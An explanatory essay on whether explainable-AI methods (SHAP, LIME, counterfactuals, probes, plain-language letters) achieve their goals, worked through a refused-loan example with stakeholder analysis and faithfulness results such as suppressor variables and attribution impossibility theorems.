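# Whether explanations of AI systems achieve what they are meant to achieve

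## What explanation methods produce, and what people want from them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research on making AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. It develops explanation methods, which are procedures that produce information about a system for people who cannot follow the system itself. The information can be scores, pictures, example cases or sentences. Nearly everyone is unable to follow many current systems, because a model that has learned from thousands of past cases may combine its inputs in ways that even its developers cannot put into words.

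*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) dates the problem to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, programs that imitated specialist reasoning in medicine, engineering and geology. Developers wanted explanations so they could test these programs, and end users wanted them before they would trust the results. It was fairly easy to produce a trace of a program's reasoning steps. But developers often found the traces hard to interpret, and end users understood little of them because the reasoning did not resemble their own. By the time researchers had worked out better explanations, the boom in expert systems was effectively over.

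### One refused loan

Lending is a useful example of what explanation methods produce, because lenders often have a legal duty to give reasons. In the United States, a creditor who turns down an applicant must state the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) dates this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Reserve Bank of India has a similar rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks what a bank under that rule should write if its model consists of several hundred decision trees, with no single coefficient to report. The bank could name the feature that seems to have mattered most, name the change that would have reversed the decision, or let a loan officer write a sentence afterwards.

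In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained a random forest, a model that pools the results of many decision trees, on 800 loan applications from 1970s Germany and tested it on another 200. One applicant wanted to repay over 48 months and had between 0 and 200 Deutschmarks in a checking account. The model estimated a 70% probability that this applicant was a bad credit risk. Anything above 25% meant refusal, a cut-off the researchers chose so that they would have enough refusals to study.

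If the bank had used a scorecard, as lenders have long done, it could show how many points the applicant lost for the long repayment period and for the low balance, and that the total was below the pass mark. A scorecard is interpretable by design, a description that *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reserves for models whose decision logic is explicit and small enough for a person to follow. A decision tree with three questions qualifies, but a forest of several hundred trees does not. For the forest, the bank has to add an explanation afterwards, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation.

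One worry about always using the readable model is that it predicts less well. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has answered that the loss is usually small in high-stakes settings, and that anyone who claims otherwise should have to prove it. But Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable by design. A readable model is also readable mainly to people with some training, so the applicant may still need help with it.

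### Explanations added afterwards

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. (On an image the scores become a heatmap, with the influential regions in colour.) *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the two methods that credit researchers study most. LIME takes data points similar to the applicant, fits a simple model to the system's outputs for them, and reads the scores off the simple model. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it serves to divide a joint gain among players. Suppose that the features become known one at a time. Each arrival changes the model's expected output, and a feature's score is the average change it makes over all possible orders of arrival:

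φⱼ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature j, and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. For the German applicant, the three largest scores belonged to the repayment period, the checking account and the credit history, and the credit history counted in the applicant's favour. The scores are figures such as +0.135, and Van den Bulck and colleagues doubt that any loan applicant can make much use of them.

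A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the system to give another output. *Constraint-Reduced MILP with Local Outlier Factor Modeling for Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives a typical example, in which an applicant earned £30,000 a year and the bank would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. To find a counterfactual, a program searches for the smallest change to the application that flips the decision. The result is easy to understand, but people can't always act on it, because the smallest change may be to something they can't control, such as their age. Even when the change is possible in principle, researchers cited in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) object that a counterfactual tells people what needs to be different but not how to achieve it. They reserve the word "recourse" for an action by which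 a person can actually obtain a different decision.

Analysis of internal representations needs a different sort of model, a neural network. Each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, on the way from input to output. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept, such as an applicant's race, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and breaks the activations into many features that a person can then try to name. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations and check whether the output changes. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) distinguishes this work, called mechanistic interpretability, from the rest of XAI by its concern with the mechanism behind the behaviour.

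*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft, did this for mortgages. The researchers had Gemma-3-12B, an open language model from Google, decide on 1,500 pairs of applications that were identical except for a name associated with Black or with White Americans. (Language models are not standard credit models, and they usually predict worse from tables of figures.) The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black-associated names and 27.27% of those with White-associated names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, so a counterfactual explanation that swapped the name would have shown no change in the decision for nearly every applicant. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through almost all of the layers. When the researchers multiplied that difference by forty and added it to certain middle layers, almost all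 of the 32 approvals they tested for White-associated names became refusals. This shows that the model's decisions can depend on the difference, but because it was multiplied by forty, the experiment leaves open whether it affected any ordinary refusal. Sparse autoencoders also did not isolate a feature for race.

The last kind of explanation gives reasons in plain sentences. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave language models the German applicant's profile, the three largest SHAP scores and the typical values among accepted applicants, and asked for an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a letter explaining that 48 months is far longer than the average of about 18 among approved applicants, that the checking account also counted against the application, and that the credit history helped. This is much easier to understand than a score of +0.135, but it puts a second model between the applicant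 and the decision, and that model can make its own mistakes.

When a language model makes the decision itself, people can ask it for its reasons, but they then have no separately computed scores to check the answer against. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare these self-written explanations with the features active inside the model, and found that the two matched poorly.

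Most of these explanations are local, meaning they explain one output, such as this applicant's refusal. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The scorecard provides both, since the points that led to this refusal apply to every applicant. With post-hoc methods, the bank has to choose. It can approximate the entire forest with one small decision tree, which gives a general picture but will be wrong about some applicants. Or it can explain the single refusal, which leaves open whether other refusals came about in the same way and so is of little use to a regulator looking for a pattern of unfair refusals.

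### Who wants an explanation, and for what

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, distinguish five classes of stakeholders (people or bodies with an interest in an AI system). The loan officer who works with the model's recommendations is a user. She wants the system to be usable, and she wants to know how far to trust it, because she will recheck everything if she trusts it too little and let errors through if she trusts it too much. Developers want to improve the model's performance and verify that it works as intended, for instance that it does not rely on an irrelevant input. The applicant is an affected party and wants to be treated fairly and ethically. The bank's managers, who decided to bring the model in, are deployers. They need their staff to accept it and need it to comply with the law. Regulators want systems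 to be trustworthy, and they want to be able to establish who is accountable when something goes wrong.

One person can belong to several classes, and other researchers classify people differently. Preece and colleagues counted both applicants and loan officers as users, and put theorists, who want to understand neural networks for scientific reasons, in a separate class.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a different kind of explanation for each class, with global SHAP scores for auditors and counterfactual explanations for affected people. This proposal is based on judgement, not test results. The goals also conflict. A counterfactual explanation that helps one applicant may teach the next how to game the model, which the bank wants to prevent.

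To compile their list of goals, Langer and colleagues ran a keyword search and collected more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that present XAI as indispensable for some goal. They identified 29 goals and, for each, separated the publications that only assert a benefit from those that investigated it empirically. The table below gives the number of publications for the two goals they treat as typical of each class.

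| Stakeholder | In the loan case | Goal | Assert a benefit | Investigated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Loan officer | Usability | 13 | 0 |
| | | Trust | 67 | 11 |
| Developer | Builder of the model | Verification | 13 | 0 |
| | | Performance | 18 | 3 |
| Affected party | Applicant | Fairness | 31 | 3 |
| | | Morality and ethics | 16 | 0 |
| Deployer | Bank management | Acceptance | 27 | 2 |
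| | | Legal compliance | 35 | 0 |
| Regulator | Supervisory authority | Trustworthiness | 13 | 0 |
| | | Accountability | 23 | 2 |

The remaining 19 goals look much the same. For finding and fixing faults, 26 publications assert a benefit and 3 investigated one. The list contains no empirical work for 15 of the 29 goals. Trust attracted the most empirical work, with 11 publications, but only 2 reported a positive effect, while 3 had mixed results and 6 were inconclusive.

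The table dates from 2021 and doesn't cover experiments run since. It was also imprecise from the start, because Langer and colleagues mostly took the names of the goals from the publications themselves. They warn that two authors may mean different things by "trust", or use different words for the same thing.

People who use the methods have somewhat different priorities from those in the literature. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about one of their recent projects. Twenty had wanted to increase trust, 20 to understand patterns in their data and 18 to debug a model. Three mentioned compliance with regulations, a goal cited in 35 publications on the 2021 list. Twenty-six of the 34 said that the explanations had helped at least moderately. This is some evidence that explanations help, but it is self-reported, and people who had found explanations useful may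 have been more willing to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues believe that in practice people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them.

So a bank can give an explanation that doesn't achieve its goal, and how often this happens is an empirical question. The notice that American lenders send to applicants they refuse shows how it can happen. Lawmakers required lenders to give reasons in order to discourage discrimination, show applicants where they fell short, and let them correct errors. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with a Shapley calculation, which divides the gap between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors in the application.

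Shanklin and colleagues construct a hypothetical applicant for whom this goes wrong. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice limited to two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the applicant had missed approval by 3.5, a counterfactual explanation limited to one change would have named credit history or credit use, both of which the notice omits.

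Ranking factors by what each would change alone does not always work. If either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, removing one changes nothing, so the ranking would give neither any weight. Suppose, however, that the figure for credit use was a clerical error. The bank has explained its decision and its arithmetic is correct, but the applicant has no reason to check the one false entry.

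## How an explanation is supposed to lead to a goal

The applicant with the clerical error received an explanation but still had no reason to look for the error. Tracing the steps that should have led from the bank's calculation to a corrected file helps explain why. Langer and colleagues set out such steps in general form, alongside their list of goals. In their model, an explanation method provides information that helps a person understand the system, and that understanding affects whether the person gets what they wanted. The model is also a loop. People ask for an explanation because they have not yet reached some goal, and if they still have not reached it afterwards, that is a reason to change the method.

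### From the method to the goal

Suppose the applicant wants to get the loan next year. The bank runs SHAP on her refusal and gets a list of scores. The list can vary in accuracy, completeness and complexity, and the bank can present it as text or as a chart. Post-hoc methods like SHAP tend to return the same sort of information whether or not the reader can use it. One remedy that Langer and colleagues discuss is a human go-between, who could be the loan officer here. The officer would have to understand the scores before she could help the applicant understand them, and she would pass on anything she got wrong.

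The applicant's understanding depends on her as well as on the list. Langer and colleagues describe understanding as a mental model, a picture of the system that a person uses to explain what it did and predict what it will do next. Everyone starts with some picture, which may be wrong. More information does not always improve it, since technical detail that helps an expert developer can hinder a novice. The reader's purpose also matters. Someone who suspects discrimination will search the scores for signs of bias, while a developer who wants better predictions will read the same scores for hints about the data. A busy loan officer will take in less than she would with more time.

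How much understanding helps also depends on the circumstances. When the stakes are high, people may need to understand more before they can judge a system. Whether the outcome was welcome also matters. Langer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kizilcec in which explanatory information changed how fair people found an outcome only if the outcome had violated their expectations. A letter explaining a refusal might therefore change how fair the decision seems to an applicant who was sure of approval, but not to one who expected a refusal, even if both understand the letter equally well.

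Langer and colleagues discuss personal characteristics only for the step from information to understanding, which seems too narrow. A loan applicant may understand that she should repay over 18 months instead of 48, but she still needs the income to do it.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) proposes an earlier and narrower model. In it, instruction gives a user a first mental model of the system, experience and explanations refine it, and a good mental model leads to appropriate trust and good performance. Hoffman and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis, mainly to show what researchers would have to measure. A revised version of the article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), calls the model "deficient" as psychology. The model also leaves out the refused applicant, who never works with the system and so has no performance to improve. Langer and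 colleagues' model includes her because it allows any goal at the end of the chain. But researchers then have to decide what reaching each goal would mean, whereas performance on a task is comparatively easy to score.

### Knowing that a system is fair, and having a fair system

A regulator who cares about fair lending wants the bank's model to be fair and wants to be able to tell whether it is. In Langer and colleagues' terms, the goal is substantially satisfied if the model is fair, and epistemically satisfied if the regulator can tell whether it is. They argue that explanations can contribute to epistemic satisfaction for every goal on their list, but to substantial satisfaction only for some.

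Understanding a model's recommendations can help people both assess their autonomy and increase it. The loan officer wants to make her own decisions rather than just sign off on the model's recommendations. If she understands what a recommendation is based on, she can judge how much freedom she really has. She also gains freedom, because she now has grounds to disagree.

The link between an explanation and the goal is much weaker when the goal is to meet ethical standards. If an explanation shows that a model lowers applicants' scores for being divorced, the regulator learns that the model falls short, but the model will keep lowering them until somebody changes it. Usability is in between, because an explanation can make a system a little easier to use, but a badly designed system may need a complete redesign.

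The 2021 list of goals describes the fairness goal as to "assess and increase" a system's fairness, without separating the two. A claim that explanations promote fairness may therefore mean that they expose unfair systems or that they make systems fairer, and evidence that they do one does not show that they do the other.

More understanding can even work against a goal. People who know little about a system often trust it without good reason. A loan officer who learns that the bank's model fails on incomplete applications can better judge how far to trust it, and she will probably trust it less. That is a failure if the bank simply wanted its staff to trust the system. But Langer and colleagues describe the goal as calibrating appropriate trust, and by that standard a justified loss of trust is a success.

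Explanations can reduce acceptance in the same way. In an earlier experiment, Langer and other researchers gave participants additional information about an automated system for selecting job candidates. The participants found the system more transparent but accepted it less. Meeting a regulator's demand for transparency may therefore reduce the acceptance that a company wants for its system.

Two goals of the same company can also conflict. An employer may have a legal duty to be open about its selection test, but it also wants the test to identify suitable people. Candidates who understand the scoring well enough can prepare for the scoring rather than the job. Langer and colleagues recommend weighing the goals of everyone involved case by case, but offer no general rule for doing so. They leave the question of which goals are legitimate to ethics and law.

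### A worked example with invented figures

Even when no goals conflict, losses at each step can add up. Suppose a bank writes to 1,000 refused applicants so that they can obtain a different decision. (All the figures here are invented.) The explanations in 80% of the letters are faithful, meaning that they accurately describe what drove the model's output. That leaves 800 applicants. Half of these understand the explanation, which leaves 400, and 60% of those can act on it, which leaves 240:

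0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

So 24% of the cases reach the goal, although no step fails for more than half the people who get to it. If the bank raised understanding from 50% to 75%, the share would rise to 36%, whereas making every explanation faithful would raise it to only 30%.

The multiplication is exact if each rate is measured among the applicants who got through the previous step. Researchers are more likely to have three separate figures: a computed faithfulness score, a comprehension test result, and a survey of what applicants are able to change. Multiplying those figures assumes they are independent, meaning that faithful explanations are as easy to understand as unfaithful ones, and that people who understand an explanation are no more able to act on it than people who don't.

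Without that assumption, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. It would be 50% if everyone who understood their letter also had a faithful explanation and the means to act. It could be zero because the failure rates at the three steps (20%, 50% and 40%) add up to more than 100%, so every applicant could be affected by at least one failure.

There are good reasons to doubt independence. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made explanations less correct and found that people understood a simulated classifier less well, at least once the explanations were bad enough. If understanding is concentrated among the people with faithful explanations, the true share is higher than 24%. But a faithful account of a complicated model may be complicated too, and Baer and colleagues cite an experiment with images in which more correct explanations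 sometimes went with worse understanding. That would make the share lower than 24%.

The last two steps could also both depend on an applicant's money and education. If better-off applicants are more likely both to understand the letter and to have the means to act on it, more than 24% reach the goal, but the benefit goes mostly to people who needed it least.

The calculation also leaves out anyone who reaches the goal without understanding the explanation.

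### Routes that bypass understanding

Langer and colleagues call understanding the "pivotal point" of all attempts to satisfy people's goals. They reason that people have to understand a system before they can tell whether it has the property they want, and that this knowledge often allows somebody to fix the system. This is convincing for goals that require someone to judge the system, but an explanation can also bring about an outcome without anyone judging the system.

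A bank that wants its staff to accept a model may only need to reassure them. *Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges that people can say they are satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared how much people felt they could rely on an AI system with what they used to make their decisions. People who used its explanations more tended to report somewhat more reliance, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less, with a correlation of −0.29. This fits the suspicion that explanations can take the place of checking, but does not establish it, because people who already trust a system may not bother with the evidence.

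Following advice blindly can also improve decisions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the loan officer judges 70% of applications correctly and the model 80%. If a persuasive explanation gets her to follow the model every time, her accuracy rises by ten percentage points, even though she has understood nothing. But she can't exceed 80% this way. To achieve complementary performance, in which a person and a system together do better than either alone, she would have to overrule the model when it is wrong. That requires appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

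Legal compliance can require even less. A bank that must state its principal reasons for refusing an applicant can fulfil that duty even if the applicant never reads them. Similarly, Buchholz (2022) points out in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation nor the draft AI Act of the time specified what a person should learn from the information it required.

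Of these three routes, checking the answer is the hardest to dismiss as a poor substitute for understanding the model. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions made with AI advice only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Suppose the model recommends refusing a loan and points to a mismatch between the stated income and the payslip. The loan officer looks at the payslip and sees that the applicant entered a monthly figure as an annual one. She makes a better decision without learning how the model weighs income. The paper limits its claim to decision making, however. A developer who wants to know whether the model's reasoning will hold up on new cases cannot find out by checking one payslip.

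Langer and colleagues can use their own distinction to answer the cases of reassurance and blind following. A loan officer who always agrees with a good model makes good decisions, which is substantial satisfaction, but she cannot tell that they are good and will not notice if the model gets worse. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) adds that it is ethically preferable to use explanations to increase trust only where people also become able to assess whether the system deserves it. This is a good reason not to aim for mere reassurance, but it concerns how explanations ought to work. Reassurance can still make staff accept a system, so understanding is not strictly necessary for that goal.

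Defenders can make a similar argument about the unopened letter. Lawmakers intended the reasons to help applicants, and a letter that nobody reads doesn't help them. But the bank's goal was to comply, and it has done so.

### What counts as understanding

To answer the point about checking, defenders have to define understanding more precisely, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) lists as an open problem. On a traditional view, only true explanations can provide understanding. But there may also be a functional kind of understanding, which requires only a grasp of how outputs vary with inputs and might be enough for most users in many situations. In the worked example, the 200 applicants with unfaithful explanations are lost at the first step on the traditional view, but some of them might still learn enough to anticipate the model's decisions, which would count as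 understanding on the functional view.

Speith, Langer and colleagues propose treating understanding as a set of abilities that researchers can test. They sort these abilities into six groups and illustrate them with a hiring system. The right-hand column shows the equivalent abilities for the loan example.

| Ability | What the person can do | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Grasp what a piece of information stands for | The applicant knows what a score of +0.135 refers to |
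| Assessing | Judge whether an output or some other aspect of the system is inadequate | The loan officer spots a mistaken refusal |
| Predicting | Anticipate the system's outputs | A debt adviser foresees which clients the bank will refuse |
| Intervening | Change the input or the system to get a certain result | The applicant changes her application and gets the loan |
| Explaining | Describe the causes of an output or how the parts produce it | The loan officer tells the applicant why the model refused her |
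| Designing | Specify the parts of a system and how they work together | A developer builds a scorecard that meets the bank's requirements |

The later abilities are usually more demanding, but which ones an explanation should aim for depends on its goal. An applicant who wonders whether her refusal was fair has to assess one output. An auditor has to assess the statistics for all applicants and predict whether the system will keep to the standard. If it does not, a developer has to intervene. Buschmeier and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, make a simpler distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something, and hold that people need both to act for themselves. For example, the applicant may know that her repayment period counted against her without knowing how to get a loan.

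On the abilities account, the loan officer who checked the payslip did understand something, because she assessed an output, and people can do that without being able to predict the system's outputs. This brings checking back into the chain, but she understood mainly the applicant's income and hardly anything about the model. If that is enough, then the claim that explanations work through understanding means little more than that people have to be able to tell good outputs from bad ones.

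Tests of ability can also mislead. People can repeat an explanation they have not grasped, or guess correctly when there are only two possible outputs. Some participants in the study by Baer and colleagues predicted the classifier accurately and then described the wrong rule. Speith and colleagues reply that careful tests can catch much of this, for instance by asking people to put an explanation in their own words or to make predictions for many hypothetical cases. They also say they are offering a useful working definition, not a complete philosophical account.

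A more radical objection is that researchers should stop trying to define understanding. Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), which Buchholz and Speith et al. both discuss, argues that terms like "interpretability" obscure the actual goals, such as safety and non-discrimination, and that researchers should address those goals directly. The mortgage experiment with paired names is an example of how they could do this, since researchers can compare approval rates without understanding a model's internals.

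Speith and colleagues think it is too early to give up on understanding. They argue that a lack of understanding causes similar problems for many goals, so it makes sense to study it once rather than separately for each goal. They add that a system may already meet every technical requirement while the people affected have no way of knowing that it does. Neither argument shows that understanding is always necessary, but both are reasons to keep it in the model.

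Buchholz describes an explanation more broadly, as a means of changing what a person believes, knows or understands. To choose a method, one first specifies what needs explaining, to whom and for what goal, then works backwards from the goal through a series of means and ends to a suitable method. He argues, for example, that a counterfactual explanation may suit an applicant who wants to contest a refusal but not one who wants approval next time, because it leaves out how causes and effects are connected outside the model. On this account, a reassured employee and an officer who checks payslips have both changed their beliefs, though only the officer has good grounds for the change. The unopened letter is the only route that requires no change of belief.

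In one of his examples, a bank refuses Anne a loan because her application contains transposed digits, but she believes her salary is too low. Once she learns of the error, she can ask the bank to correct it, although she knows no more than before about how the model works. Langer and colleagues, who allow for degrees of understanding, could call this shallow understanding, in which case much of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". Knowing this little would also have been enough for the applicant with the false entry for credit use. But what applicants learn has to be true. If the bank had confirmed Anne's belief about her salary, she might have spent the next year trying to get a raise.

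## Whether the explanation describes the system

An explanation method can fail before anyone reads its output, by giving an inaccurate account of what drove the model. In the invented example of the 1,000 letters, 80% of the explanations were faithful, but a real bank would struggle to measure this. It would need a reliable record of what drove each output, and with that record it would hardly need the explanations. Much of what researchers know about faithfulness therefore comes from models small enough for people to see how they work.

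### One formula, two sets of scores

SHAP's appeal rests partly on a proof. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) considered methods that explain a model's output by adding up a score for each feature. They proved that, among these methods, only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the average output. A missing feature must score zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall.

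The proof leaves open how to work out f(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known, and there is more than one way to do it. With two features there are only two orders of arrival, so the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ [ f({1}) − f(∅) ] + ½ [ f({1, 2}) − f({2}) ]

where f(∅) is the expected output for someone who knows neither feature. Swapping 1 and 2 gives the score for the other feature.

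Suppose a bank's files contain two entries on missed payments, x₁ from its own records and x₂ from a credit bureau. Each is 1 for a missed payment and 0 for none. The two entries always agree, and half of all applicants have missed a payment. The bank's model uses only the bank's own entry. Its output is f = x₁, where 1 means high risk. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) analysed this model, without the lending example, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. For an applicant with a 1 in both entries, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the scores for the two entries must add up to 0.5.

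The result depends on f({2}), the expected output for someone who knows only the bureau's entry. One option is the conditional expectation, which averages the output over applicants whose bureau entry is 1. They all have a 1 in the bank's records too, so the expected output is 1. The other option is the marginal expectation, which keeps the bureau's entry at 1 but fills in the bank's entry from the whole population. Half of those entries are 1 and half are 0, so the expected output is 0.5.

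| | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| f(∅) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f({1}) | 1 | 1 |
| f({2}) | 0.5 | 1 |
| f({1, 2}) | 1 | 1 |
| Score for x₁ | ½(0.5) + ½(0.5) = 0.5 | ½(0.5) + ½(0) = 0.25 |
| Score for x₂ | ½(0) + ½(0) = 0 | ½(0.5) + ½(0) = 0.25 |

Both columns are correct. The marginal scores measure how the output changes when somebody changes one entry and leaves the rest of the file alone. Changing the bureau's entry doesn't affect the output, so it gets 0. The conditional scores measure how much knowing an entry tells you about the output. Knowing either entry is enough to know the output, so the two split the credit.

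Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but these are hard to compute, so they used marginal expectations as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world, so an explanation of the program should describe what changing an input would do. With conditional expectations, a feature can get a nonzero score even though the model never uses it. But marginal expectations also have a drawback, because they average over cases that never occur, such as an applicant with a missed payment in one record and none in the other. A more complicated model may behave oddly in such cases, which would affect the scores.

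In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a simple model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, then set each applicant's features to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal scores. This result was almost guaranteed, because for such a model the marginal score is exactly how much the prediction changes when a feature is set to its average.

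Their other experiment favoured the conditional version. They took data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a model to predict it. Rankings based on the conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist looking for genes to test doesn't care which of several correlated genes the model happened to use.

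A regulator might want either version. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, the conditional version still gave body mass index a score, because it correlates with features the model did use. That could help a regulator who suspects a model relies on a stand-in for race, but it would mislead one who wants to know which features the model uses. A bank that reports "SHAP scores" without naming the version hasn't said which of these purposes the scores suit.

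### Features that cancel noise

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a score that describes the model accurately. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example in which a model has to predict a target z, which is either −1 or 1. The first feature is the target plus some noise, x₁ = z + η, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = η. The second feature is unrelated to the target, so it can't predict z on its own. But subtracting it from the first removes the noise, so the model f = x₁ − x₂ is always right. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

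When z = 1 and the noise is −2, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = −2, and the model correctly outputs −1 − (−2) = 1. Both features average 0, and for a linear model the marginal SHAP score is the feature's weight times its distance from its average, so x₁ scores −1 and x₂ scores 2. The only feature that is informative about the target on its own therefore seems to count against the correct answer, while the noise seems to count heavily in its favour. Conditional SHAP doesn't solve the problem. If the noise is normally distributed, x₁ gets a score between 0 and 0.5, and x₂ gets one between 0.5 and 1. x₂ gets this credit because it determines the target once x₁ is known, even though it carries no information about the target by itself.

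Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe how a doctor could misread an explanation. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model may use age to work out whether a patient's reading is unusual for their age. A doctor who sees a high importance score for age might wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease, or that the model is faulty. Similarly, a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be using it to discriminate or to remove the influence of sex from another feature.

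One proposed condition is that a feature should get a score only if it is statistically associated with the target. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations all violate this condition, as do the weights of a linear model. Even a scorecard that anyone can read can therefore lead people to assume wrongly that a feature with a weight is associated with the target.

One objection is that the model does subtract x₂, and a method that gives x₂ no score would conceal this. A developer who deleted the column because of a zero score would ruin the model. Haufe and colleagues could accept this, because they claim that faithfulness to the model is not enough for people's purposes. To tell discrimination from noise removal, a regulator also needs to know how the features relate to each other and to the target in the data.

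Pattern, one of the methods that use that information, scores each feature by how closely it varies with the model's output and gives the suppressor exactly 0. But Wilming and colleagues note that their analysis covers only a linear problem with two features, and that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, a 2021 benchmark, found that many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present, but it also used linear data.

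### What a score cannot reveal about nearby cases

Loan applicants mostly want to know what would happen if something about their application changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many models, SHAP scores are not a reliable way to predict this.

For example, suppose a model uses only income, and gives one applicant a 40% chance of approval and applicants on average 60%. The scores have to add up to the difference, and income is the only feature, so its score is −0.2. The score is the same whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the applicant's chance. It compares her with people whose incomes may be far from hers, so it doesn't show what the model does with incomes close to her own.

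The theorem extends this to models with any number of features. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over some set of comparison cases. Linear means that if the model just adds up a separate contribution from each feature, each score depends only on that feature's contribution. Both SHAP and Integrated Gradients qualify. (Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual one.)

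Now suppose somebody uses only the scores to decide whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising a model in which it lowers the output, and specificity the probability of recognising one in which it raises the output, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof shows that for any score, and any behaviour close to the applicant, there is a model that has both.

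The proof assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough. Most neural networks meet this requirement, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them. The proof also requires some comparison cases from outside the neighbourhood of interest. Its most debatable assumption is that the user has to be right about every possible model. Banks train their models on real data, and the resulting models might be much better behaved than the ones in the proof.

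Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and computed scores for 20 test cases. They then varied one feature at a time and compared the scores with how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at showing whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods that use only inputs close to the case, including LIME, could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images. So the theorem seems to describe a practical problem, at least for neural networks.

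The theorem doesn't show that SHAP scores mismeasure how the difference from the average divides among the features, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for whole groups can succeed. In the earlier example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit raised an applicant's risk score by 4 only when they occurred together. A single score of 4 for the pair would have been more informative than 2 for each.

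### Explanations of untrained networks

Nobody can work out the correct heatmap for a large image classifier by hand, but researchers can check whether a heatmap depends on the classifier at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for a heatmap). In one, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmap at each stage. In the other, they trained a new network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a heatmap hardly changes in either test, it cannot describe what the network learned.

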